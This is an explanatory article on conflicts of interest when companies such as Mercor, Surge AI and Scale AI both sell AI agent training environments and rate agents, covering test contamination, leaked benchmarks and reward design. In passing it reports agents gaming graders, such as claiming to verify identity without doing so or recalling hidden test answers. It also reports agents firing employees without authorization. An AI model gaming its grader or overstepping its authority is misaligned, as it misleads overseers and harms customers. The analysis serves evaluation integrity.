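# Conflicts of interest when one organization both trains and certifies AI agents

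## How AI agents are trained, tested and certified

An AI agent is a language model that completes jobs by operating software, taking many steps such as looking up an order, editing a spreadsheet or issuing a refund. The developer, the company that builds the agent, needs somewhere for it to practise and often buys simulated workplaces from the vendors that make them. To find out whether the finished agent is safe to use, customers, insurers and governments look to assessors, the organizations that evaluate, rate, audit or certify AI systems.

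Some companies both train and certify AI agents in the same field of work. Such a dual-role firm has a conflict of interest because it judges the results of training it sold. Accountants, credit rating agencies, testing laboratories and examination boards have all faced similar conflicts. The problem takes a particular form with AI agents because training and testing use nearly the same equipment.

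### Training an agent

A training environment is a simulated setting in which an agent attempts tasks and receives scores. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel in which the agent must build a pivot table from raw data. A grader (a program, a model or a person) compares the table with a correct one and scores it. Training software then uses the score to adjust the agent's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves.

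Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, describe the whole cycle for a customer-service agent. They work at Surge AI, a vendor, and they built a fictional online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records (customers, orders, products, warranty terms) and 23 software tools for searching and changing them. One turn of the cycle runs like this:

1. The agent receives a task. A customer wants to return a part, say, and the agent must work out from the purchase date, the return window and the condition of the part whether she can have a refund.
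2. The agent attempts the task 16 times, each time in its own copy of the shop.
3. A second language model grades each final answer against a list of criteria that human experts wrote for that task. One criterion, for a different task, is that the answer should point out that a power supply is too weak for the graphics card.
4. The score is the share of criteria that the answer meets, so an answer that meets three out of four scores 0.75.
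5. The training software compares the scores and changes the weights, so that whatever the agent did in its better attempts becomes more likely.

The last step calculates a credit for each attempt. Group relative policy optimization, the common method that Mehta and colleagues adapted, uses the formula $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\mu$ the average score of all attempts at that task and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. For example, if there were four attempts instead of 16, with scores of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the average would be 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.18, so the credits would be about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training would then strengthen what the agent did in the best attempt and weaken what it did in the worst. If all four attempts had scored 0.75, every credit would be zero and the agent would learn nothing, which is why developers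 want tasks that their model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

In this cycle, the agent learns whatever raises its score, since nobody explains to it what good service is. In effect, whoever writes the grader decides what the agent will learn to do. That can include tricks that satisfy the grader without doing the work, such as looking up the solution. For this reason, the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important quality of an environment.

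### Testing an agent

After training the model on 1,000 tasks, Mehta and colleagues tested it on 150 unseen tasks from the same shop. This time an answer passed only if it met every criterion on the task's list. The model passed 25.37% of these tasks before training and 36.76% afterwards.

Both phases used the same shop, tools and style of grading, but they used the scores differently. Training uses the score to change the model, while an evaluation reports it to a reader and leaves the model unchanged. The chipmaker NVIDIA sells software for both purposes. According to *Environments*, a page of its documentation, a grader's scores become benchmark results in evaluation and the reward signal in training. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts a library of environments, tells its users that training environments and agent evaluations "are the same abstraction".

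Public tests can become training material just as easily. In τ-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents, one language model plays a customer with a goal, the agent answers using a database and a set of company policies, and a program then checks whether the database ended up in the expected state (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on some of the retail tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and tested them on other retail tasks. They used the program's check as the training reward and did not have to rebuild anything. The larger model's success rate rose from 46.7% to 53.9%, but the smaller model's fell from 41.2% to 40.2%, so practice on a test does not always raise the score.

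Testers also have considerable discretion. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, describes a test in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. One grader assesses the conversation for empathy and clear explanation, another checks that the refund went through, and a third checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. The tester has to choose these checks and can choose badly. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

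Assessors also use judgment in choosing which figures to report. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in three tries is 98%, and the chance that it succeeds all three times is 42%. Anthropic recommends the stricter figure for agents that deal with customers, who expect reliable behavior every time. But both figures are true, so an assessor who leans a little toward the developer can report the higher one without falsifying anything.

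### From benchmark to certificate

Scores reach the outside world in several forms, and people use the names loosely.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. Developers use benchmarks to guide their work, and buyers use them to choose products. When the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft guidance in January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* listed business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports.

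A *safety evaluation* tests for harm rather than general skill. In a simulated shop, it could count how often the agent issues an incorrect refund or exposes a customer's personal details, two failures that Mehta and colleagues mention. Developers use such evaluations to decide whether to release a model, and governments rely on them too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government institutes have found safety problems in unreleased models, and that the developers addressed those problems before release.

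A *safety rating* summarizes the evidence as a grade for people who will not read it. Some ratings grade a model on its test results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" on the AILuminate benchmark under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers deliberately tried to break its safeguards. Other ratings grade a company. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), working largely from public information, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company got more than a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that these grades do not certify how safely any individual model performs.

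Brundage and colleagues define an *audit* as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets a standard. They want auditors of leading AI developers to see confidential material, and they say users, investors, insurers and policymakers need the findings.

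ISO, the international standards body, describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A higher body may accredit the certifier, which means confirming that it is competent and impartial. The assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee, according to the ISO vocabulary that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces.

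Companies can already get their AI agents certified. Intercom, which makes a customer-service agent called Fin, announced that it had earned a certificate under the AIUC-1 standard and told customers that this gave them "independent validation" of its systems. For an AIUC-1 certificate, outside firms such as the British certifier BSI audit the company's policies and controls, and testers attack the agent every quarter with more than a thousand risk scenarios. Insurers also have a stake in certification. The startup behind AIUC-1 sells insurance for agents, and one of its founders told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model version the audit covered, because the company seeking the certificate decides what to submit for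 audit.

People can often check a benchmark score by inspecting the tasks or running them again, but anyone who has only a grade or certificate has to trust the assessor's tests and judgment.

### Conflicts of interest and independence

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* was written for medicine by a US expert committee. It defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or recognition, will unduly influence a judgment that should serve a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone, so calling a situation a conflict doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. The committee adds that small gifts may influence decisions and that people may not notice when this happens.

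Professionals who are told they have a conflict of interest often answer that people should judge their decisions, not their finances. The committee replied that most people affected by a decision cannot judge it, that those who can may be able to only after the damage has occurred, and that many decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons for either choice. The same problems arise in rating AI agents. A retailer that buys a customer-service agent usually cannot repeat the assessor's tests and may discover an error in the rating only when the agent mistreats customers. And some agents will always fall on the line between "Good" and "Very Good".

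IESBA (2024), the board that writes the international code of ethics for accountants, sorts the threats to an accountant's judgment into five categories. Three of them concern promoting a client's position, growing too close to the client and giving in to pressure. The remaining two matter most for dual-role firms:

- The *self-interest threat* is the risk that a financial or other interest will inappropriately influence the assessor's judgment.
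- The *self-review threat* is the risk that an assessor will fail to evaluate properly some earlier work, its own or a colleague's, on which its present judgment relies.

Self-interest and self-review are separate threats, although a firm that reviews its own work usually has a financial stake in the result too. If a charitable foundation paid all of an assessor's costs, so that the result did not affect the assessor financially, the self-interest threat would mostly disappear. The self-review threat would remain if the same people had also built the agent's training environment. If they had overlooked a kind of fraud when writing the training tasks, they could easily overlook it again when writing the test.

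IESBA also distinguishes between independence of mind and independence in appearance. *Independence of mind* means reaching a conclusion without influences that compromise the assessor's judgment. *Independence in appearance* means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the assessor's judgment had been compromised. An assessor can have either one without the other. For example, a tester at a firm that both trains and certifies agents may be fair-minded but still look compromised, while a tester with no visible ties to a developer may be influenced by the hope of a job there.

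The medical committee distrusted talk of merely "perceived" conflicts because it suggests that no real conflict exists until somebody has given in to it. This fits with IESBA's distinction better than it first seems to, because outsiders can observe contracts and fees but not a state of mind, so rules on conflicts have to address the circumstances. Appearance also matters because an accurate rating is of little use to buyers if nobody believes it. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, calls independence crucial to public trust in evaluation results.

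### A fictional vendor

In a hypothetical example of the conflict, a vendor sells one developer customer-service environments for $4 million a year, a plausible sum given the real contracts that Barber and Denain describe. The vendor also charges the developer $300,000 for a published safety rating of the developer's customer-service agent.

The rating brings in about 7% of the $4.3 million. If a poor grade led the developer to move just a tenth of its environment purchases to a competitor, the vendor would lose $400,000 a year, more than it earned from the rating. Assume that the vendor's testers are competent and honest. Bias can still get into the rating through four channels:

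1. **Training that leaks into the test:** the agent has practised in the vendor's environments, so it may do well on the vendor's test because the tasks and graders are familiar, whether or not it is safe elsewhere.
2. **Revenue from other sales:** a harsh rating puts the $4 million at risk.
3. **Judging one's own work:** the vendor's environments helped to shape the agent's behavior, so a finding that the agent is unsafe is partly a finding against the vendor's own product.
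4. **A customer that chooses and pays its assessor:** the developer pays the $300,000 and can take its next rating to a more lenient firm.

The $4 million environment contract and the developer's freedom to switch raters both create self-interest threats, but they can occur separately. A firm that sold only ratings would have no environment contract to protect, but it would still have to please the developer that hired it. If test material leaks into training, it inflates the score before the assessor forms an opinion, so even an impartial assessor using the same test would publish the same inflated result.

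## Companies that sell training environments and also publish evaluations

The fictional vendor earned far more from training than from rating. Real vendors probably do too, judging by the few prices that people in the business have disclosed.

### What developers pay

Barber and Denain spoke to nine people at developers and environment startups and got written answers from nine more. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and a very complex software-engineering task can occasionally reach $20,000. An environment that is a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned figures around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product like Slack, the office messaging program.

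A vendor can sell the same environment to several developers or exclusively to one. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much. Such a deal gives one developer practice material that its competitors can't get, and they can't tell what they missed.

One employee of an environment startup estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 to 20 times. This is one person's impression of one company's orders, and it is based on requests, not dollars. Still, it suggests that a vendor tempted to protect one part of its business would protect its training-environment business.

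In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a January analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 new companies selling environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers, so losing one customer could ruin them. The larger vendors started out selling human-written or human-labeled data and later added environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that one of them, Surge AI, has annual revenue close to $1 billion. Its competitor Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of the $614 million came from companies that make AI models.

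These totals include every kind of training data, and nobody has published a reliable figure for environments alone. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, but this figure doesn't separate out environments either. Most environment startups keep their products closed and supply them under exclusive contracts, according to Kourabi and Patel. So outsiders can usually find out what a vendor offers, and sometimes who its customers are, but seldom which products each customer bought.

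### Mercor

Mercor recruits lawyers, bankers and other professionals to write training material for AI models. It also runs a benchmark called APEX-Agents. Vidgen, Fennelly and other Mercor staff, including Brendan Foody, one of its two chief executives, introduced the benchmark in *APEX-Agents* (2026). The benchmark has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. An agent works on each one inside a simulated company with documents, spreadsheets and emails.

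Mercor's public web page *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* ranks models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers by their scores on these tasks. The same page advertises training datasets "built by the same expert network". One of them, also called APEX Agents, is listed in Mercor's catalogue *Off-the-shelf data*. It contains 2,620 tasks, including 830 in finance, 590 in consulting and 530 in law. Mercor doesn't publish its price, but a set of that size would cost about $0.5 million to $5.2 million at the usual prices that Barber and Denain heard. A developer can therefore license training tasks from Mercor in the same three professions in which Mercor will rank the developer's agent.

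Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes training open models on 1,928 of the tasks the company sells. Mercor reports that these tasks have "the same shape" as its benchmark but share none of the benchmark's simulated companies or prompts. One model's success rate on the benchmark rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, and Mercor published the gain as evidence that its data works.

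The same people have worked on both training and evaluation. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026), who had all helped write the benchmark paper, announced an earlier gain of this kind. This overlap exposes the benchmark to the self-review threat, because a mistaken idea of what makes a good legal memo could end up in both the practice tasks and the test.

Mercor has made conflicting statements about whether the test is private. It describes the entire dataset as open-source, but in the FAQ on the same page it says the full task set "stays private so that models can't be trained on it". The September post shows that the original 480 tasks are public, with all their files. Mercor labels a revised version, *APEX-Agents 1.1*, "For evaluation only", but a developer that downloads the tasks could still train on them.

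Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its largest customers, The Information reported. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* shows a ranking led by two of Google's Gemini 4 models, with 84.2% and 82.4%, followed by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 with 80.1%. These customers build the strongest models and would lead an honest ranking too, so their top places aren't evidence of favoritism. But each score has a margin of error of more than four points, which is larger than the gaps between these scores. An innocent-looking choice about how to run the test could therefore change the order, and readers couldn't detect it.

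Mercor now sells both training and evaluation to ordinary businesses. It raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, according to Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (2026). For each business customer, Mercor builds a private benchmark from that company's own standards and then trains a model to do better on it. Part of the training runs on simulated office programs made by Deeptune, a company Mercor bought in July. There's less room for deception here than in a public ranking, because the business that pays for the benchmark also uses the agent and will notice if it performs badly. But the business may not notice right away, and until it does, it has only Mercor's own measurement of how well the training worked.

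### Surge AI and Turing

Surge AI built CoreCraft, a simulated computer-parts shop in which Mehta and colleagues trained a customer-service model. The company also used CoreCraft to rank 15 leading models on a separate set of tasks. Surge presents CoreCraft as part of a series of "RL environment benchmarks", where RL stands for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards an agent for good scores. The environment and the benchmark are therefore a single product line for Surge.

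Surge's research blog also lists benchmarks for tax, law, accounting, spreadsheets and coding, and a combined index on which Surge ranks new models as they come out. In June 2026, Surge reported training a small model on 1,000 scoring guides from ComplexConstraints, a benchmark it had published earlier that month. In September, it described training another model on GDP.pdf, its benchmark of professional documents. OpenAI included GDP.pdf in its release of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic cited it when presenting Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

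One of Surge's benchmarks, HANDBOOK.md, comes close to a safety evaluation. It tests whether agents can follow company policies of up to 124 pages. Surge reported that no leading model scored above 25% and that some models fired employees without authorization or sent expired medical records to insurers. A business deciding whether to let an agent handle its personnel files could easily read such a result as a safety rating.

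Surge has worked for the developers it ranks. It wrote in 2023 about how Anthropic used its services to train and evaluate Claude, and in September 2026 about recruiting researchers for an Anthropic alignment study. It had also built a set of mathematics problems for OpenAI. In November 2026, Surge published a comparison of coding models in which every Claude model beat every GPT model. Its author, the product executive Nick Heiner, had also co-written the CoreCraft paper. Surge had reasons to please both companies, and the result could be correct, so the ranking does not establish that Surge favored Anthropic.

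Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* offers selected developers the chance to train on a full dataset, evaluate the resulting model themselves, and pay only if the data "moves the metrics that matter". This protects the buyer from paying for useless data, but it also ties Surge's income to a test score, and Surge doesn't state which metrics count. If a developer chose one of Surge's own benchmarks, Surge's payment would depend on a test it had written itself.

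Turing also sells both training environments and evaluations, mostly to AI developers. It claims to have more than 300 environments and to work with nine out of nine leading AI developers, and it displays the names of Anthropic, Gemini and Nvidia. It advertises coding benchmarks as "reusable across evaluation, SFT, and RL". SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on examples of good answers. A developer could buy one of these benchmarks, train a model on it and then quote the model's score. *Building Production-Ready RL Gyms for Commercial Agent Workflows Across 4 Platforms*, Turing's case study of environments for commercial software, describes how the company's graders fed scores into "the client's training harness" but does not name the client.

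### Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI was for years one of the largest suppliers of training data, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024 and all the main AI developers among its customers, according to Kourabi and Patel. In February 2025, while Scale was still a leading supplier, the US AI Safety Institute authorized it as the first outside company to assess models on the institute's behalf, FedScoop reported. Scale and the institute would develop the tests together. Developers could volunteer their models for testing and decide whether to share the results with the government.

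Scale AI wrote in its announcement that "independent entities" would conduct the technical testing, meaning entities independent of the government. Most of the developers likely to volunteer were buying or had bought training data from Scale, and Scale didn't explain in the announcement how it would keep its testers separate from that business.

Later in 2025, Meta invested $14 billion in Scale and hired its chief executive. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind then cut ties with Scale. Kourabi and Patel explain that developers wanted to keep Meta from learning which data they needed most. Some of Scale's staff moved to Meta, including to its safety and evaluation teams.

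Developers left Scale because a competitor might see their orders, and there's no sign that they objected to its grades. Mercor had similar trouble in 2026, when Meta suspended its work with the company after a data leak, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Both episodes show how quickly large customers can leave, and a vendor's managers would have that in mind when a bad grade was about to appear, though neither proves that a vendor would lose customers over a harsh rating.

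Meta's investment also created a conflict that the fictional vendor didn't have, because Scale may now have to grade its own investor's products. Scale still publishes rankings. Scale AI's *SEAL LLM Leaderboards* includes MCP Atlas, which tests how well models use software tools, and a coding benchmark with a public and a private set of tasks. In October 2025 Scale announced a collaboration with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Mercor, another vendor, also has a developer among its backers. Nvidia, which makes the Nemotron models as well as chips, invested in Mercor's November funding round.

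Scale also still sells environments. It has written that nearly half of its new training-data projects involve them, and that open models trained in them improved on "the corresponding public benchmarks". Scale AI's catalogue *RL Environments* includes practice tasks "built for" particular versions of OSWorld, a public test of how agents operate a computer. Selling preparation for someone else's test is less of a conflict than selling it for one's own, because the vendor doesn't control the result, but it still makes the test scores less informative.

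### How closely the roles overlap

A company can sell training environments and publish evaluations without the two roles overlapping. How serious the conflict is depends on whether the company trains and tests agents in the same field of work, and whether it does so for the same developers.

A company that trains and evaluates models in the same field risks leaking test material and reviewing its own work. If it evaluates a customer's model, its other sales to that customer are also at stake. These risks combine when a company evaluates a customer's model in the same field in which it sold that customer training, as Mercor and Surge AI appear to do. Both offer training in office work and rank their own customers' models on office work. But neither has disclosed which of those customers bought which tasks, so Google DeepMind, for example, could be paying Mercor for something other than law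 and finance.

A vendor may also have a conflict of interest when it ranks a developer that buys nothing from it. It may want to win that developer's business, or to make its existing customers look better by comparison. Scale sells training in tool use and publishes a ranking of tool use. It seems to have moved toward this position, because important developers have reportedly stopped buying from it.

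The conflict is weaker still when the training and the evaluation cover fields with little in common. Surge's Hemingway-bench ranks models on the quality of their writing, while its off-the-shelf catalogue covers coding, office work, documents and technical reasoning. Training on spreadsheets is unlikely to inflate a model's writing score. But a developer angry about its score could still buy its coding environments elsewhere, so Surge would still risk losing revenue.

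| Company | Sells for training | Offers as evaluation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Tasks and simulated workplaces in law, finance, consulting and other fields | Public APEX rankings | Same field, shared customers |
| Surge AI | Environments and datasets for office work, coding and reasoning | Public rankings in many of the same areas | Same field for most tests, shared customers |
| Turing | More than 300 environments | Benchmarks that developers can also train on | Same field, sold mainly to developers |
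| Scale AI | Environments for using tools and computers | Public rankings, tests developed with a US government institute | Same field, several large customers gone |
| Mechanize | Software-engineering environments | – | Vendor only |
| Andon Labs | – | Vending-Bench and other agent tests | Assessor only |

Lists of AI companies sometimes include both vendors of training environments and test makers, but a firm on such a list doesn't necessarily do both. Kourabi and Patel name Mechanize as a vendor, but that alone doesn't make it an assessor. Andon Labs builds tests, including one in which a model has to run a simulated vending business for a year, according to its entry in AI Engineer's conference directory. Its main customers are AI developers, so it has to satisfy the companies whose models it tests, but the entry doesn't describe it selling training environments.

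The companies' own websites show that they both sell training environments and publish evaluations. None of the reporters and analysts cited here alleges that Mercor, Surge AI, Turing or Scale AI has skewed a result to please a customer. Huxiu comes closest, reporting unconfirmed talk in the Chinese industry about buying test questions to climb rankings, but it does not link this to any particular firm. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because the contracts that would reveal a motive are mostly secret.

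Other organizations also publish scores from these companies' benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI carries Mercor's benchmark on its site, and Surge reports that six of its benchmarks have joined an index published by another company, Fireworks. A buyer who sees a score there may never learn that the company behind the test also sells training for it.

### Developers that test themselves

Some developers produce training environments or data themselves instead of buying them from vendors, which saves them the vendor's profit margin and keeps their training plans confidential. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" of environments lately. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human-written data, according to Kourabi and Patel.

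OpenAI also wrote GDPval, a test of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts compare a model's work with a human professional's. In January 2026 the best model on it was OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, whose work tied with or beat the human's about 71% of the time. A company that trains the model, writes the test and reports the results has a more complete conflict of interest than any vendor, but also a more obvious one. Readers can discount the result because OpenAI's name is on both the test and the model, whereas a score from Mercor or Surge looks like an outsider's opinion.

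A developer that buys a stake in a test maker can end up somewhere between testing its own models and having them tested independently, since the tests keep their old name after the ownership changes. Scale AI's rankings, for example, still appear under Scale's name.

### A standard tied to insurance

AIUC, the startup behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, promotes the standard, backs the certificate and sells insurance for agents. It has also partnered with the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, to offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, a widely used examination of how a company protects its customers' data, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune. Nothing in her account suggests that AIUC sells training environments, so it isn't a dual-role firm in the sense used here.

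Insurance could make AIUC stricter, because if an agent it has certified and insured wrongly pays out thousands of refunds, AIUC may bear the loss. A company that only publishes rankings has no such loss to fear if it rates an agent too generously. But an insurer cares most about the harms its policies cover, and an agent can cause harms they don't cover. AIUC also gains when more companies seek the certificate, which gives it some reason not to make the standard too hard to meet.

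Desai calls the joint offering "a promising step" and adds that better methods can't guarantee credible results unless the assessors are independent. She has a stake in this because she heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. She wants customers to ask whether the firm that tested an agent's safeguards also helped to design them. Customers can't tell this from an AIUC-1 certificate alone, because outside firms carry out the audits and each may have other business with the company it examines.

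## How training on a vendor's environments can raise scores on its tests

Even honest testers at the fictional vendor would overrate an agent that had trained in the simulated shop where they test it. The agent has already learned which tool looks up a warranty and how the refund rules work, so it will probably outscore an equally capable agent that has not trained there.

Test contamination means that a system has trained on material from the test it later takes. A system that has trained on a benchmark's "contents or formats" may score higher than it would on unseen data, according to *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Formats matter because a vendor can keep every test task out of its training products, as Mercor reports doing, and still sell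 practice on tasks in the same format.

### What training and test can share

The most obvious overlap is a task that appears in both training and the test. An agent that has practised on the task can learn its answer, for example that a particular customer's refund should be $64. That answer is useless in a real shop, where the customer doesn't exist. This overlap can occur without cheating, because test tasks and their solutions end up on public websites, and developers collect text from those sites for training.

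Tasks can also differ in their details but come from the same template. Barber and Denain heard from people in the industry that one simulated office program may support hundreds of tasks, and the easiest way to write that many is to vary a few. In one template, for example, a customer might want to return a product some number of days after buying it. If the date always decides whether the return is allowed, the agent can learn to check the date and ignore the rest of the message. It will pass new tasks from the template, even with unfamiliar names and products, but it may fail a real customer whose product arrived broken, because the right answer then depends on more than the date.

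Even if a test uses new templates, it may run on the same simulated software as the training. During training, the agent learns the software's quirks, such as a search tool that shows only the first ten orders. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people use AI to throw together "a buggy website which isn't useful". An agent that has learned to work around a copy's bugs has an advantage in any test that runs on the copy, but the real website has different bugs. Some of what the agent learns does carry over to real software. If a copy of Excel is faithful, an agent that can build a pivot table in the copy can build one in Excel, so its higher score is partly deserved.

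When the same people write the practice tasks and the test, the effect is harder to notice, because anything they overlook, such as forged receipts, is missing from both. Vendors can't easily avoid this overlap, because writing tasks and writing tests take the same skills. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the best task writers were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used".

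Finally, training and test may use the same grader. A language model that grades customer-service answers might give credit for the sentence "I have verified your identity" without checking closely whether the agent did so. An agent trained with this grader learns to write the sentence, and it gets credit again in the test even when it gives a thief someone else's refund.

### Measuring the advantage

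A second test, written by an outsider, can show how much familiarity with the vendor's environments raises an agent's score. Suppose Agent A has practised in those environments and Agent B hasn't. Both agents take the vendor's test and the outsider's test, each of which has 400 tasks.

| | Vendor's test | Outsider's test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Agent B | 84% | 82% | 2 points |

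Agent A leads by eight points on the vendor's test, but Agent B leads by two on the outsider's. The vendor's test seems to be slightly easier, since even Agent B does two points better on it. Agent A does 12 points better. The estimated advantage from having trained with the vendor is what remains after subtracting the difference in difficulty:

$$(92 - 80) - (84 - 82) = 10 \text{ points}$$

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. All four pass rates contain some luck, because a different 400 tasks would have given slightly different results. The variance of a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks is $p(1-p)/n$, and the variances of the four rates add up:

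$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08 + 0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.84 \times 0.16 + 0.82 \times 0.18}{400}} \approx 0.036$$

The standard error is therefore about 3.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, but the size of the advantage is quite uncertain. It is also unclear whether Agent B is better, because its two-point lead on the outsider's test has a standard error of 2.8 points. The vendor's test is misleading on its own, because a buyer who saw only the first column would find an eight-point lead for the other agent, with a standard error of 2.3 points, and would reasonably take it for a clear win.

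The estimate's main assumption is that without the vendor's training, Agent A would also have scored two points higher on the vendor's test than on the outsider's. The estimate could be wrong for an innocent reason. If the vendor's test has more refunds and the outsider's has more complaints, and the training made Agent A better at refunds, some of the ten points would be real skill. Comparing Agent A with its version from before the training would help, as would checking that the outsider's tasks cover the same kinds of work.

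The calculation also assumes that neither developer has trained on the outsider's test. If Agent A's developer had, Agent A's score of 80% would be too high and the ten-point estimate would be too low. If Agent B's developer had, the estimate would be too high.

A vendor's 400 tasks may provide much less evidence than 400 independent tasks would if many were made from the same templates. If two tests each had 400 tasks made from 20 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 between the results of tasks from the same template, the standard error of the difference between their scores would rise to about 6 points. A 10-point difference could then plausibly be due to chance.

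An assessor can't tell from the ten points alone which overlap produced them, but could find out by changing one thing at a time: testing with new templates in the same shop, then with the old templates in a different shop, then with human graders instead of the usual one.

### Leaked tasks and lucky scores

SWE-bench Verified shows how far identical tasks can spread even when nobody is selling them. OpenAI put together this set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects in 2024, and for a long time most developers quoted their scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to stop too, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

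OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one of its own and one each from Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the wording for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of the description and the fix. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks.

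OpenAI also found that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. These were difficult tasks, so the share among all 500 is probably lower. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the task description.

Flawed tests and exposure to test tasks during training make each other worse. If a test rejects correct answers, a model may be able to pass only if it has learned which answer the test accepts. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled release notes that mention a parameter the hidden test required. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

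OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found much less leakage. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were broken, which checking for leaks had done little to reveal.

There is also evidence for the subtler kind of contamination, in which a model practises on material similar to the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on visitors' votes for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied how much of it came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other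 tasks. A vendor's customer also buys practice that resembles the test, though an agent may learn more in a simulated shop that is useful elsewhere than a chatbot does from Arena conversations.

Singh and colleagues also found a way to raise a score without training on the test. The Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was due to chance, but a developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from it.

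This effect grows with the number of attempts. If the scores of equally good versions have a standard deviation of ten points, the higher of two scores will be about six points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had complained about its treatment there. They disclosed this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on opinions of the Arena. A dual-role firm could create the same problem with good intentions if it let a customer run its test every week to track training progress, then rated the version that scored highest.

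### Agents that learn what the grader rewards

As long as a grader rewards good work, an agent trying to do good work and an agent trying to do whatever the grader rewards will behave identically, so a test with the same grader can't distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

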